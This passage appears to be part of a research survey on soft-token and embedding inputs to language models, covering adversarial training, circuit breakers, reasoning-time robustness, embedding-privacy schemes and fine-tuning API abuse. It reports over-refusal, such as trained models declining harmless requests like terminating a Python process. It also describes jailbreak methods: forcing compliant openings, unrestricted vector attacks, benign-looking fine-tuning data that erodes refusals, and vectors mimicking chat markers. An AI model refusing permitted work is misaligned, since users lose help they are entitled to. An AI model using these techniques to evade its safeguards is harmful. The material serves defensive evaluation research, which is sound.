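Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into an early part f and a later part g, then trains it to give good replies when an attacker changes the vectors passing between them:

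g(f(x) + δ).

A small change at that depth might correspond to a large change in wording, so the trained region could include prompts far from the original. Stephen Casper and co-authors had earlier proposed a version in which the attack makes the correct answer less likely without aiming at any particular bad one. The attack in the later paper aims at specific harmful replies.

### What the training achieved against typed attacks

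Xhonneux and colleagues tested five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests. CAT made all five more resistant to typed attacks on average, although the only attacks used in its training were vectors. On Zephyr, the rewriting attack PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. PAIR still often succeeded on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral. Fine-tuning Gemma with a variant of their method but without the vector attack didn't improve resistance, so the attack was responsible for the gain.

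They also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well models resisted vector attacks in training and how well they later resisted GCG. All the models were variants of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies there were only four.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) later tested several defences on 100 harmful requests and found a large gap in this protection. One attack, Inpainting, starts from a harmful reply and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text, to write prompts that would naturally lead to that reply. Another, Best-of-N, tries many random variations of the request. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, such as questions about killing a computer process, that the model answered.

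| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
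| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Training on vectors nearly stopped GCG and Best-of-N but barely affected Inpainting. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues explain that the training covers inputs near each request in its dataset, while a natural rewording, for example in the past tense or another language, may be far from all of them. Their version of CAT set no limit on how far the vectors could be changed, so in principle the search could reach every token. But it took only a limited number of steps and explored little of that space.

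*MixAT* (2025) combines vector attacks with typed ones in training, on the grounds that either kind alone generalises poorly. It did better than CAT, but Inpainting still succeeded 77% of the time. Distributional adversarial training, proposed by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, uses the diffusion model to write 1,000 prompts for each harmful reply, keeps the 16 most effective, and applies the vector attack to those. Training on these prompts without the vector attack cut Inpainting's success rate to 23% but left Best-of-N's at 88%. The two parts of the method therefore address different weaknesses, and vector training doesn't replace varied prompts.

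The 36% in the table may be too low. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) reports attacks that broke the same published model on 47% of requests. On a version built from Qwen 2.5, the attacks reached 44%, compared with 18% in the original paper. Most of the difference came from PAIR, whose success on Llama rose from 8% to 38%, so these scores depend heavily on how well a tester implements each attack.

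Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that this training had mostly taught the Qwen model to repeat one sentence. Of its 100,000 replies to harmful requests, 99.66% were identical. When the researchers wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model no longer refused directly. It usually produced broken text, but sometimes complied. This weakness matters because vector attacks usually work by forcing a compliant opening.

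Their own method lets the attacked model write its reply, then trains the model to move its next-token probabilities at every token towards those of a frozen copy given only the plain request. The model can therefore learn to recover after starting a harmful reply. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded fell to 8% on Llama and 14% on Qwen. But the Qwen model answered only 31.2% of the harmless prompts, down from 84.0%. In one example, it called terminating a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing it.

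### The cost that standard tests miss

These losses hardly show up on knowledge tests. CAT cut the share of harmless prompts that Llama 3 answered by about 20 percentage points, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only fell from 63.8% to 63.7%. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that such exams are usually run without the chat format. A model can therefore score well on them while refusing most requests in conversation.

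The R2D2 model refused both "Tell me a story" and a similarly worded request for bomb instructions, but answered both when they began with "Could you please". It had learned to refuse commands phrased like those in its training data, whatever their subject. In a separate experiment with Gemma, training against larger vector attacks made the model more resistant but less useful, and some settings left it with no useful ability.

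Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, offer a theoretical reason for this trade-off. Let U be the set of directions in embedding space that affect whether the model recognises a request as harmful, and let v be the direction that most increases its tendency to answer. The part of v outside U is

r = v − P_U v,

where P_U keeps only the part of a vector that lies in U. If r isn't zero, a small step along it makes the model more inclined to answer while it still understands the request as harmful.

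Removing every such direction would require a model whose willingness to answer depends only on how harmful it judges the request to be. Chen, Liu and Cao show that several fixed parts of the usual design, including normalisation and residual connections, generally contribute to r. The trainable parts would have to cancel those contributions without making replies to harmless requests worse. The result depends on assumptions about how the model represents harm. It also applies only to tiny steps along r, so training could still force an attacker to move much further along r before the model complies.

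### Circuit breakers and a stronger test

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a different defence, which redirects the model's internal representations when they begin to lead to harmful output. The same defence nearly stopped image jailbreaks on Chameleon. In the paper's tests, an attack that optimised input embeddings without limiting their size succeeded on only 15.7% of requests with Mistral and 9.6% with Llama 3.

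Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted those figures in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* because unrestricted attacks in other fields normally succeed every time. They switched to following the sign of the gradient and started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, which raised success to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. When they then collected 20 replies to each request, one every five steps, and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, success rose to 100% on both models.

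The last change makes the test much easier to fail. If each reply independently had a 20% chance of being harmful, at least one of 20 would be harmful about 99% of the time. But the first two changes alone made the attack several times more successful, which shows that the original test was too weak.

The same attack also succeeded every time on Llama 2, Vicuna and an earlier Mistral model, none of which had circuit breakers, so its result doesn't show whether the defence helped. Typed attacks are a better test. In Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues' comparison, circuit breakers cut GCG's success rate from 39% to 3% but left Inpainting's at 92%.

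### Soft tokens against a model that reasons

A provider can also try to make a model safer by having it reason for longer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which might help them detect that an instruction comes from an attacker. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, including with soft tokens.

The soft-token tests used mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker controlled the vectors there. The aim was to make the model answer 42, or give the correct answer plus one or times seven. The researchers sampled the model's reasoning on a set of training problems and tuned the soft tokens to maximise

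log p(reasoning, attacker's answer | problem, soft tokens).

They then tested the same soft tokens on new problems. When the goal was always 42, the vectors could store the answer, as in the failed audits of unlearning. The vectors couldn't do this for the other two goals, because the target changed from problem to problem.

With no limit on the vectors, adding more soft tokens quickly brought the success rate close to 100%. The vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings. The "+ x" connections described earlier might explain why such lengths help. If each layer can move a vector by only a limited amount, later layers will hardly change the direction of a very long one, so the attacker's signal could pass through the network almost intact. Zaremba and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

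They also ran a version that shrank the vectors back to the average embedding length every few steps. Longer reasoning made attacks with these soft tokens less successful on nearly all the tasks, though a fair number of attacks still worked well at the longest reasoning times tested. The model was most vulnerable when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. It sometimes reasoned for longer under attack, so the attacks didn't work by cutting its reasoning short.

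The researchers caution that the limit on length made the search harder, so a better search might do more damage. They didn't use soft tokens to seek harmful information. When they tested such requests in text, an attacker language model consistently succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. It often did so by removing the harmful intent from the question, and the researchers argue that many of the resulting answers didn't break the target model's rules.

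### When longer reasoning helps

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split on 12 open reasoning models. They increased the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of instructions planted in documents to about 75%, and became better at not revealing a secret in its prompt. But longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every setting.

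The planted-instruction test included a clear rule to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning gave the model more chance to apply that rule. Whether a request is harmful is often a matter of judgement, so there may be no clear rule for the model to apply.

The benefit reverses if an attacker can read the reasoning. Suppose each token has a small chance p of revealing something dangerous. The chance that L tokens reveal it at least once is

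1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. They add that hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may call outside tools while it thinks.

All of these tests used typed attacks. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, gave the attacker gradients and control of the pixels, which is closer to an attack through soft tokens. They compared three models with different amounts of adversarial training on images. Each model had to name an object's shape, colour or texture, and the attacker tried to force a wrong answer. As a simple way to use more computation, they added a correct description of the object, told the model to trust it over the picture,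 and repeated the description up to five times. The table shows the average number of gradient steps the attacker needed when each colour value could change by up to 64/255.

| Adversarial training on images | Steps needed without the description | Steps needed with five repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light (FARE-LLaVA-1.5) | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy (Delta2-LLaVA-1.5) | 25.4 | 63.2 |

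The description more than doubled the work needed to fool the heavily trained model but hardly protected the others. With a smaller budget of 16/255, the lightly trained model benefited more, and its average rose from 18.8 steps to 27.2. McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps when attacked inputs resemble something the model has learned to handle, so a model that can't make sense of an altered picture gains little from more instructions about it.

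Repeating a sentence isn't reasoning, and even 63 steps take little compute for someone who has the weights. The researchers tested actual reasoning only on images that others had altered to fool different models. On those images, a 20-billion-parameter model gained little from thousands of reasoning tokens until the researchers trained its image encoder to resist attacks.

This could explain why Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped against length-limited soft tokens but failed almost completely against unrestricted ones, since vectors of ordinary length are more like the model's usual inputs. If so, combining vector training with longer reasoning might work better than either alone. None of the experiments above tested that combination against soft tokens.

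### An upper bound or an impossible test

Zaremba and colleagues suggest that soft-token attacks might give an upper bound on an attacker's success. Since typed prompts are a subset of vector inputs, this must hold for the worst cases:

worst reply to any n typed tokens ≤ worst reply to any n vectors.

An experiment measures the attacks its search found, which may be weaker than the worst case. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2, attacks that added soft tokens did worse than GCG, which searches over ordinary text tokens. Treating the soft-token result as an upper bound would therefore have underestimated an attacker limited to text.

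*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) also argues that testing a model only by varying its inputs can establish only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. The paper proposes attacking the weights and internal activations as well. The success of some of these attacks correlated with that of held-out input attacks, and brief fine-tuning gave a conservative estimate of what those input attacks could do. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, this result doesn't show that soft tokens would give an equally reliable estimate.

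A vector search that approaches the true worst case can be too strong to compare models. Schwinn and Geisler's attack broke all five models they tried, with or without a special defence. A score of 100% on every model is a valid upper bound, but it doesn't show which models typed attacks break often and which they break rarely. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for closed models and recommend it as a sanity check. If a new defence appears to withstand unrestricted vectors, the most likely explanation is a badly tuned attack.

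Testers can learn more from vector attacks by capping each vector's length or the number of soft tokens, or by counting the steps needed to break the model, and then comparing defences. But a limited attack no longer bounds what typed prompts can do, because many of them lie outside the limits. The four Gemma variants show that such a test can help predict GCG's success. It would poorly predict whether reworded requests succeed, since Inpainting still broke Llama 3 on 88% of requests after the model had been trained against vectors.

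## What developers gain from embedding and soft-prompt interfaces

Attackers who had gradients, unrestricted vector inputs and enough tries have broken every model they attacked, so a provider needs a good reason to accept vectors. Developers want to use them to adapt a model to a task, connect their own encoders, shorten long documents, study models and keep text private. The strength of each reason depends on what a developer could use instead.

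### Which products accept vectors

Earlier versions of vLLM accepted vectors only through an interface where the sender supplies the entire prompt, including the markers that separate system instructions from the user's turn. vLLM now also accepts vectors inside chat messages, so a developer can mix text and vectors in any message, including the system message, and the server adds the markers. Bryce1010 (2025), a contributor who proposed a version of this option, wanted to use one copy of a model with several customised embedding tables.

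NVIDIA and Amazon support prompt embeddings in their serving software. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a guide to its NIM servers, lists five uses: privacy, specialised embedding models, caching, elaborate preprocessing and multi-stage pipelines. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for Dynamo, another serving system, also claims better privacy. Dynamo leaves the option off by default and limits each upload to 10 MB, enough for just over 600 vectors of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, written for Amazon's AI chips, makes no privacy claim. It recommends the option when another system, such as a multimodal encoder or a retrieval pipeline, has already produced the vectors.

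Caching is the weakest of these reasons. Looking up a row of the embedding table takes almost no computation, and a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, while a token's ID takes up four. Providers save far more computation by storing the results of the layers above the table, which they can do with ordinary text input.

Customers can also rent a model that accepts vectors. Protopia AI's listing on Amazon's marketplace, *Nvidia Nemotron-3-Super-120B-FP8 Stained Glass Enabled* (updated in July 2026), offers an open NVIDIA model to companies that want to hide their prompts from the host.

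Soft-prompt services have declined. IBM used to train soft prompts for customers of its watsonx.ai platform, but by June 2025 it offered this for only two older models, according to IBM's *Choosing a foundation model to tune* (2025). *What's new for watsonx as a Service* records that IBM deprecated the feature that month, and *watsonxai v23 is now generally available* (2025) announced its removal from version 2.3 of the software in December. IBM lists low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of changes to the weights, as another way to adapt a model.

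None of these products lets customers send vectors to a closed frontier model.

### Adapting a model to a task

Suppose a company wants a model to sort customer messages into complaints and questions. In prompt tuning, it trains a soft prompt of p vectors on labelled examples and places it before each message. If the model's embeddings have d entries, the company trains and stores

p × d

numbers. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tested this on Google's T5 models using SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. They compared it with fine-tuning all the weights, and with GPT-3 given written instructions and a few examples.

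| T5 model | Numbers in the model | Numbers in a 100-vector soft prompt | Result with the soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77 million | 51,200 | Matched a GPT-3 model over 16 times larger |
| Large | 783 million | 102,400 | Beat the largest GPT-3, over 220 times larger |
| XXL | 11.1 billion | 409,600 | Matched full fine-tuning |

Soft prompts lagged behind full fine-tuning on smaller models and matched it only on the largest, which also did well with a single trained vector. Five separately trained soft prompts for that model averaged 90.5 on SuperGLUE's development set, and a majority vote among them scored 91.3.

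Models with soft prompts also did better on some unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the model with a soft prompt scored 66.8 on textbook questions, compared with 54.3 for the fully fine-tuned model. But the soft-prompt model did slightly worse on two of the six new question sets.

The provider also benefits because it can keep one copy of the model and process requests for many tasks together, each with its own soft prompt. Full fine-tuning would require a separate 11-billion-parameter copy for every task.

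Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, provides much of the same saving. It leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and B and A share an inner dimension of 8, the company trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers for that matrix. Sixteen soft tokens contain the same number in a model with embeddings of length 4,096, though LoRA usually changes many matrices. Once the provider has added BA to W, the model runs at its usual speed. Soft prompts take up positions in every request, and *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient fine-tuning, lists this overhead as a disadvantage.

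Written prompts also work better now. Lester and colleagues' comparison used written prompts with the 2020 GPT-3, which had little training in following instructions, so it probably overstates what a company would gain over a written prompt today. Yang and colleagues still expect soft prompts to suit tasks that change too often for fine-tuning. Even if they are right, customers needn't send vectors, because the provider can train the soft prompt from labelled examples, as IBM's service did.

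### Connecting other encoders

A hospital might train an encoder that turns heart traces into vectors. These vectors can preserve details that a written description would leave out because nobody thought to mention them. They generally match no token, so the hospital needs some way to submit them directly to a language model.

vLLM supports a version of this for pictures, accepting vectors of the right length that a separate vision encoder has already produced. The proposal for several custom embedding tables is similar. One customer might add embeddings for chemical symbols and another for a rare language, while both use the same copy of the layers above.

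Vectors can have the right length and still mean nothing, like the ten vectors of random numbers in Dynamo's example request, which the server should accept. To make its vectors meaningful, the hospital must train an adapter between its encoder and the language model, normally with gradients from that model. It can do this with an open-weight model and then rent a server to run the model. With a closed model, the provider would have to supply gradients or train the adapter.

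Retrieval rarely needs vector input. A typical retrieval system turns a question and a collection of documents into vectors, finds the documents whose vectors lie closest to the question's, and pastes their text into the prompt. The search vectors usually come from a different model and have no meaning as input to the language model. A pipeline needs an embedding interface only if it sends the language model vectors made for that model, for example to save space.

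### Compressing long documents

Long documents take a lot of memory because each layer of the model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. The model uses this store, called the KV cache, to process later tokens. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache at 84 GB for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model processing 128,000 tokens.

They replaced the document's cache with a much smaller one that they trained in advance. They first trained it to predict the document's text. It memorised the document almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model then answered other kinds of question poorly. They next had the model write questions and answers about sections of the document, and trained the small cache on these until the model's next-token probabilities came close to those it gave with the section in its context.

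This worked much better. Averaged across the tests, the small caches used 38.6 times less memory than reading the full text, with the same quality, and let the server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second at its peak. The method also worked on a 484,000-token grammar book that was too long for the model to read at once. Conventional cache compression methods started to lose quality when they halved the cache's size.

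Training for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes per document on eight high-end GPUs, or four GPU-hours. That much computation makes sense for a company handbook that thousands of employees consult, but not for a contract that one lawyer reads once.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried storing the document in a LoRA. On the grammar book, the trained cache beat a LoRA of about the same size by 4.5 points on a translation measure. The cache also did less damage to the model's other abilities. As the LoRA grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, while enlarging the trained cache to 0.96 GB lowered accuracy only to 54.3%.

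These savings don't require an embedding interface like vLLM's, which accepts vectors only at the model's input, while a trained cache contains vectors for every layer. The customer could also upload only the document, and the provider could train the cache from it and store the cache on its own servers.

Compressing text into input vectors has so far mostly allowed models to reproduce the text exactly. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes single trained vectors, much like those of Kuratov and colleagues, that make a frozen model write out a stored text. This may not help a reader who has questions about the text, because the failed first attempt at a trained cache showed that a model can recite a document and still be unable to discuss it.

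### Research and audits

Vector inputs let researchers run experiments on a model that text doesn't allow. For example, they can test an input halfway between two words, measure how much one position can hold, or add noise to an input gradually. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment that added noise to trained vectors, from 5% to 100% of a vector's length, and measured how well the model could still reconstruct the stored text. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, in much the same way for four kinds of noise.

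Auditors can use input vectors to look for behaviour that typed prompts miss, as Schwinn and colleagues did with supposedly deleted knowledge. But soft tokens can also force a model to give answers it never learned, so auditors have to be careful about what they conclude.

Researchers can do all this on their own copies of open-weight models. A public embedding interface would matter mainly for closed models, but it would not provide the gradients that most of these experiments use. An auditor would get more from private access to both the embedding interface and gradients, under an agreement with the provider.

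### Whether vectors keep text private

NVIDIA says customers can protect sensitive text by converting it into embeddings before it reaches the server. The code in its complete example for NIM looks up each token of a question about France's capital in Llama 3.1 8B's embedding table and sends the rows unchanged, so anyone with the same table can recover the question.

Suppose the table contains only three tokens, with two numbers each:

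| Token | Embedding |
|---|---|
| my | (1, 0) |
| flu | (0, 2) |
| cancer | (3, 0) |

Suppose a patient's computer sends the embedding (3, 0). The host finds that row in the embedding table and reads "cancer". Real tables have thousands of columns and many more rows, but the lookup works the same way. Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues at Protopia AI therefore treat knowing the unaltered embeddings as equivalent to knowing the text, unless the tokenizer or table is secret (*Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences*, 2025). A host that runs the model usually has both the tokenizer and the table.

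Sending embeddings might stop an employee from accidentally reading a prompt in a server log. But NIM returns the reply as ordinary text, which often repeats much of the question. NVIDIA's design lets customers transform the embeddings before sending them, so any real privacy depends on that transformation.

### What noise and rotation change

An obvious transformation is to add random noise. If the patient's computer sends (2.6, 0.3) instead of (3, 0), the vector is 0.5 away from "cancer", about 1.6 from "my" and 3.1 from "flu", so the host can still recover "cancer" by picking the nearest row.

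With more dimensions, lookup can survive far more noise. Let D be the distance between two tokens' embeddings, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each of d dimensions. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, but it confuses the two tokens only if it moves the vector more than D/2 towards the wrong one. The chance of that is

Φ(−D/2σ),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. With 2,048 dimensions and σ = D/10, the noise is about 4.5 times as long as the distance between the tokens, yet the chance of confusing them is about one in 3.5 million. Even if all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary were that close, lookup would fail at most about 4% of the time.

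Noise degrades the language model's performance more. Roberts and colleagues found that fixed noise lowered the model's average benchmark performance by 20 percentage points before the noise gave any protection against lookup.

Another approach is to rotate every embedding by a secret amount. A quarter-turn moves "cancer" from (3, 0) to (0, 3), where the nearest row is "flu". But rotation doesn't change a vector's length, and only "cancer" has length 3, so its length still identifies it. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching lengths recovers nearly 100% of tokens when the customer uses the public table.

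Their own method therefore combines rotation with private fine-tuning of the table. The customer rotates the model's weights to match and uploads them, so the server can compute without seeing the original vectors. Without rotation, the correct token was among the attacker's ten best guesses over 35% of the time, even after fine-tuning. With rotation, that rate was at most 1.3% for the strongest attack they tested. The server can still see distances between vectors and repeated tokens, which a better attack might use. An ordinary embedding interface can't support this method, because the server has to run the customer's modified weights.

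### Learned transformations

Protopia's Stained Glass Transform keeps the language model unchanged. For a sequence of embeddings x, a second network computes a shift μ(x) and a noise scale s(x), and the customer sends

x + μ(x) + s(x)·u,

where u is fresh random noise. Training rewards the network for preserving the language model's predictions and for making the original embeddings hard to recover. Roberts and colleagues report that the transformed inputs lowered Llama 3.3 70B's average benchmark performance by only 0.38 percentage points, while nearest-token lookup failed on 98.2% of tokens.

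A method that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another. Lookup failed on 99.98% of tokens in an earlier variant of the method because the variant had learned to push each embedding in the opposite direction. But an attacker who looked for tokens at the most common distance rank, near the far end of the list, failed only 3.2% of the time.

The share of hidden tokens can also overstate how much private information is safe. On a small Llama model, lookup failed on 87% of tokens after the recommended kind of training, but the recovered text still contained 47% of the personal information by the researchers' measure. Another variant reduced this to 1.6%, but it did not limit the total information in the vectors, which a different attack might extract. The larger models were trained for longer and hid more tokens, but the paper doesn't report how much personal information could be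 recovered from them.

A host may be able to learn what a protected prompt says without recovering its tokens. In one of vLLM's examples, a user's message contains vectors followed by the words "Summarize the above." A host could add the same request to a customer's protected prompt and read the answer. If the model can still summarise the transformed document for the customer, it should be able to do so for the host. This is an argument rather than a test result, but the lookup figures don't rule it out. Protopia encrypts each token of the reply as the model produces it, which keeps the reply out of logs but wouldn't stop a host that alters the software from reading it.

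Yukhimchuk and colleagues' design makes this harder because the customer keeps the private embedding table and the final layer that turns vectors back into words.

Soft prompts can similarly hide a system prompt's wording. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes replacing a company's system prompt with optimised vectors that have the same effect. Looking up the tokens nearest to these vectors recovered little more of the original prompt than a random baseline did. However, anyone who can run the vectors through the model can still see what they do.

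### Sending vectors from deeper in the model

In split inference, the customer's device runs the first few layers and sends the results to a server, which runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a server with the full model can often recover the customer's text from these results. The server guesses the input embeddings, runs them through the same early layers, and uses gradients to adjust them until the results match what the customer sent. It then looks up the nearest tokens. On ten models, this recovered between 92% and nearly 100% of the tokens in general questions and medical consultations.

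Rounding optimised vectors to tokens often produces useless text, but this hinders the attack less here because the vectors the server is trying to recover came from real tokens. Fan and colleagues found that common noise defences didn't stop the attack, and that noise in carefully chosen directions worked better.

Keeping more layers on the device can help. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recovery became less accurate when the model was split at deeper layers, though the test used a simple decoder and only about 1,100 examples. An attacker can use a language model to guess the tokens that lookup misses. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes an attack that fills each gap by using the surrounding words to choose among the five nearest tokens.

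Predictable text is especially easy to recover. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), an attack on GPT-2 after six layers recovered 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia text, 65% in code, and all of them in clinical notes written from templates. Text can also be recovered from vectors that represent whole passages. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) reports that 66% of the short questions in one collection were recovered exactly from their search vectors.

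A customer who distrusts the host can instead run an open model themselves or rent hardware that isolates the computation from the operator. Yukhimchuk and colleagues note that this isolation relies on specific hardware and a large amount of trusted software, and that timing may still reveal sensitive details. Even so, such hardware protects ordinary text without changing the model or its inputs.

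### Which uses need vector input most

The ranking below is a judgement about how much each use would lose if a hosted service accepted only text, pictures and sound.

| Rank | Use | Best replacement | What the developer would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encoders for other kinds of data | Descriptions in words | Details that the words leave out |
| 2 | Learned privacy transformations | Isolated hardware or a private copy of the model | The whole method, though its protection is uncertain |
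| 3 | Research and audits | Open models, or private access to closed ones | Some experiments on closed models |
| 4 | Compressed documents | Caches that the provider trains from text | Control over the training |
| 5 | Task adaptation | LoRA, written prompts or soft prompts that the provider trains | Little, for most tasks |
| 6 | Caching or sending unaltered embeddings | Text | Nothing |

The strongest use of these interfaces is connecting an unusual encoder to a model, but this is also the use that a closed provider supports least well if it only accepts vectors. The developer needs gradients to train the encoder's adapter, and anyone who already has an open-weight model can get them without a provider's help.

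## What a provider risks by accepting vectors, and how the risk can be limited

The risk and usefulness of vector input both depend on whether the model's weights are public and on who chooses the vectors. A customer can upload their own, or the provider can train a soft prompt from the customer's examples and keep it on its servers. What an attacker gains beyond what text, images and fine-tuning already allow differs across the four resulting cases.

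### Open weights

If a model's weights are public, an attacker can download and retrain it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how well this works on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tried each attack on each model with 40 different settings, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a knowledge test. Without that condition, some attacks produced models that complied with harmful requests but did poorly on the knowledge test. One model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

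A grader scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Six ways of fine-tuning on harmful data produced average scores between 0.76 and 0.84, and every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In a smaller test, low-rank fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93. An attack through the embeddings had a comparatively mild effect on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

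This seems to conflict with Schwinn and colleagues' finding that soft tokens did at least as well as fine-tuning on Llama 2. The scoring probably explains part of the difference, because a vague or incoherent reply could count as a success for Schwinn and colleagues but scores low in *TamperBench*. Either way, an attacker who has the weights doesn't need a host that accepts vectors.

A host does contribute computing power, though, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. A soft prompt is a small file, and Schwinn and colleagues found that one set of soft tokens can work on many different requests. One person with the hardware could make such a file for a large model and share it with many others, who could upload it to any company that hosts that model. A text suffix can be shared in the same way, but the host can search its traffic for the text.

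Soft prompts made by strangers are a risk to honest developers. A file offered as a customer-service prompt might also make the model recommend a fraudulent website, and looking up the tokens nearest to its vectors might not reveal this.

An attacker gains least when the model is open and the host trains the soft prompts itself. The attacker could already fine-tune a private copy, which is at least as powerful, with nobody screening the data. The host also keeps more control than it would with hosted fine-tuning, because the model's weights don't change and deleting a harmful soft prompt restores the original model exactly.

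### A closed model that accepts uploads

An attacker can't retrain a closed model privately, but uploading vectors could let them submit points between the embeddings of real tokens and estimate gradients by sending many queries. If the model also takes images without rounding them to discrete codes, the attacker can already do a version of both, and vectors would add direct control over the inputs without going through an image encoder. Nobody has measured how much this would help an attacker against a closed frontier model, since none accepts vectors from customers.

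The provider would also have to disclose more about the model. Customers need to know the length of its vectors, and most would want the embedding table as a starting point for tuning. Publishing the table gives an attacker the vectors of the real tokens, though it doesn't reveal gradients.

The risk depends heavily on how the interface builds the prompt. If a closed provider copied vLLM's completions endpoint, where the sender supplies the whole prompt, users could leave out the provider's safety instructions. They could also write the first words of the model's reply, which many jailbreaks are designed to force. Plain-text completion endpoints have the same weakness.

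vLLM's chat endpoint, where the server adds the markers that show who is speaking, is safer, but a user could still try to send vectors that act like a marker. A service can search text for markers and remove them. With vectors it would have to decide how close to a marker's embedding is too close, and a vector further away might have the same effect.

### Soft prompts that a closed provider trains

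If the provider trains the soft prompt on examples from the customer, the customer never chooses or sees the vectors and still sends later requests as text. The closest evidence comes from commercial fine-tuning services, where the provider also runs the training on examples that customers supply.

Misusing those services has been cheap. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) mentions an attack through OpenAI's service that cost less than $0.20. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), providers responded by screening the training data, mixing in safety examples, testing the finished model and classifying its outputs. These defences can catch openly harmful data. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected an entire job if it flagged a single example, and that its filters blocked the researchers'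 early attempts to disguise harmful material.

The survey of the fine-tuning lifecycle reports that one method still defeated all four layers on GPT-4. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* why checking examples one at a time can't be enough. Every example in their attack was harmless by itself, and the dangerous information was in a pattern across many of them. On OpenAI's service, the attack got the fine-tuned model to answer harmful multiple-choice questions. This is a weaker result than getting a model to write out full instructions, because each multiple-choice answer reveals little. The attack also evaded a stronger monitoring system that the researchers had built, which caught other attacks.

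*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) sets stricter requirements for an attack. The dataset must be small, contain no harmful text or hidden codes, and look like an ordinary customer's. The paper gives a price of $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4o, so one pass over 100 examples of 200 tokens each would cost 50 cents. If harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, better screening won't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made open models more harmful, even when the developer didn't intend it.

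None of these studies tested soft prompts. Soft prompts seem to be better at bringing out abilities a model already has than at adding new ones, and removing refusals requires no new abilities, so it would be prudent to expect a soft-prompt service to share this weakness. Attacks that first have to teach the model something new, such as a private code, may be harder to carry out with a few vectors.

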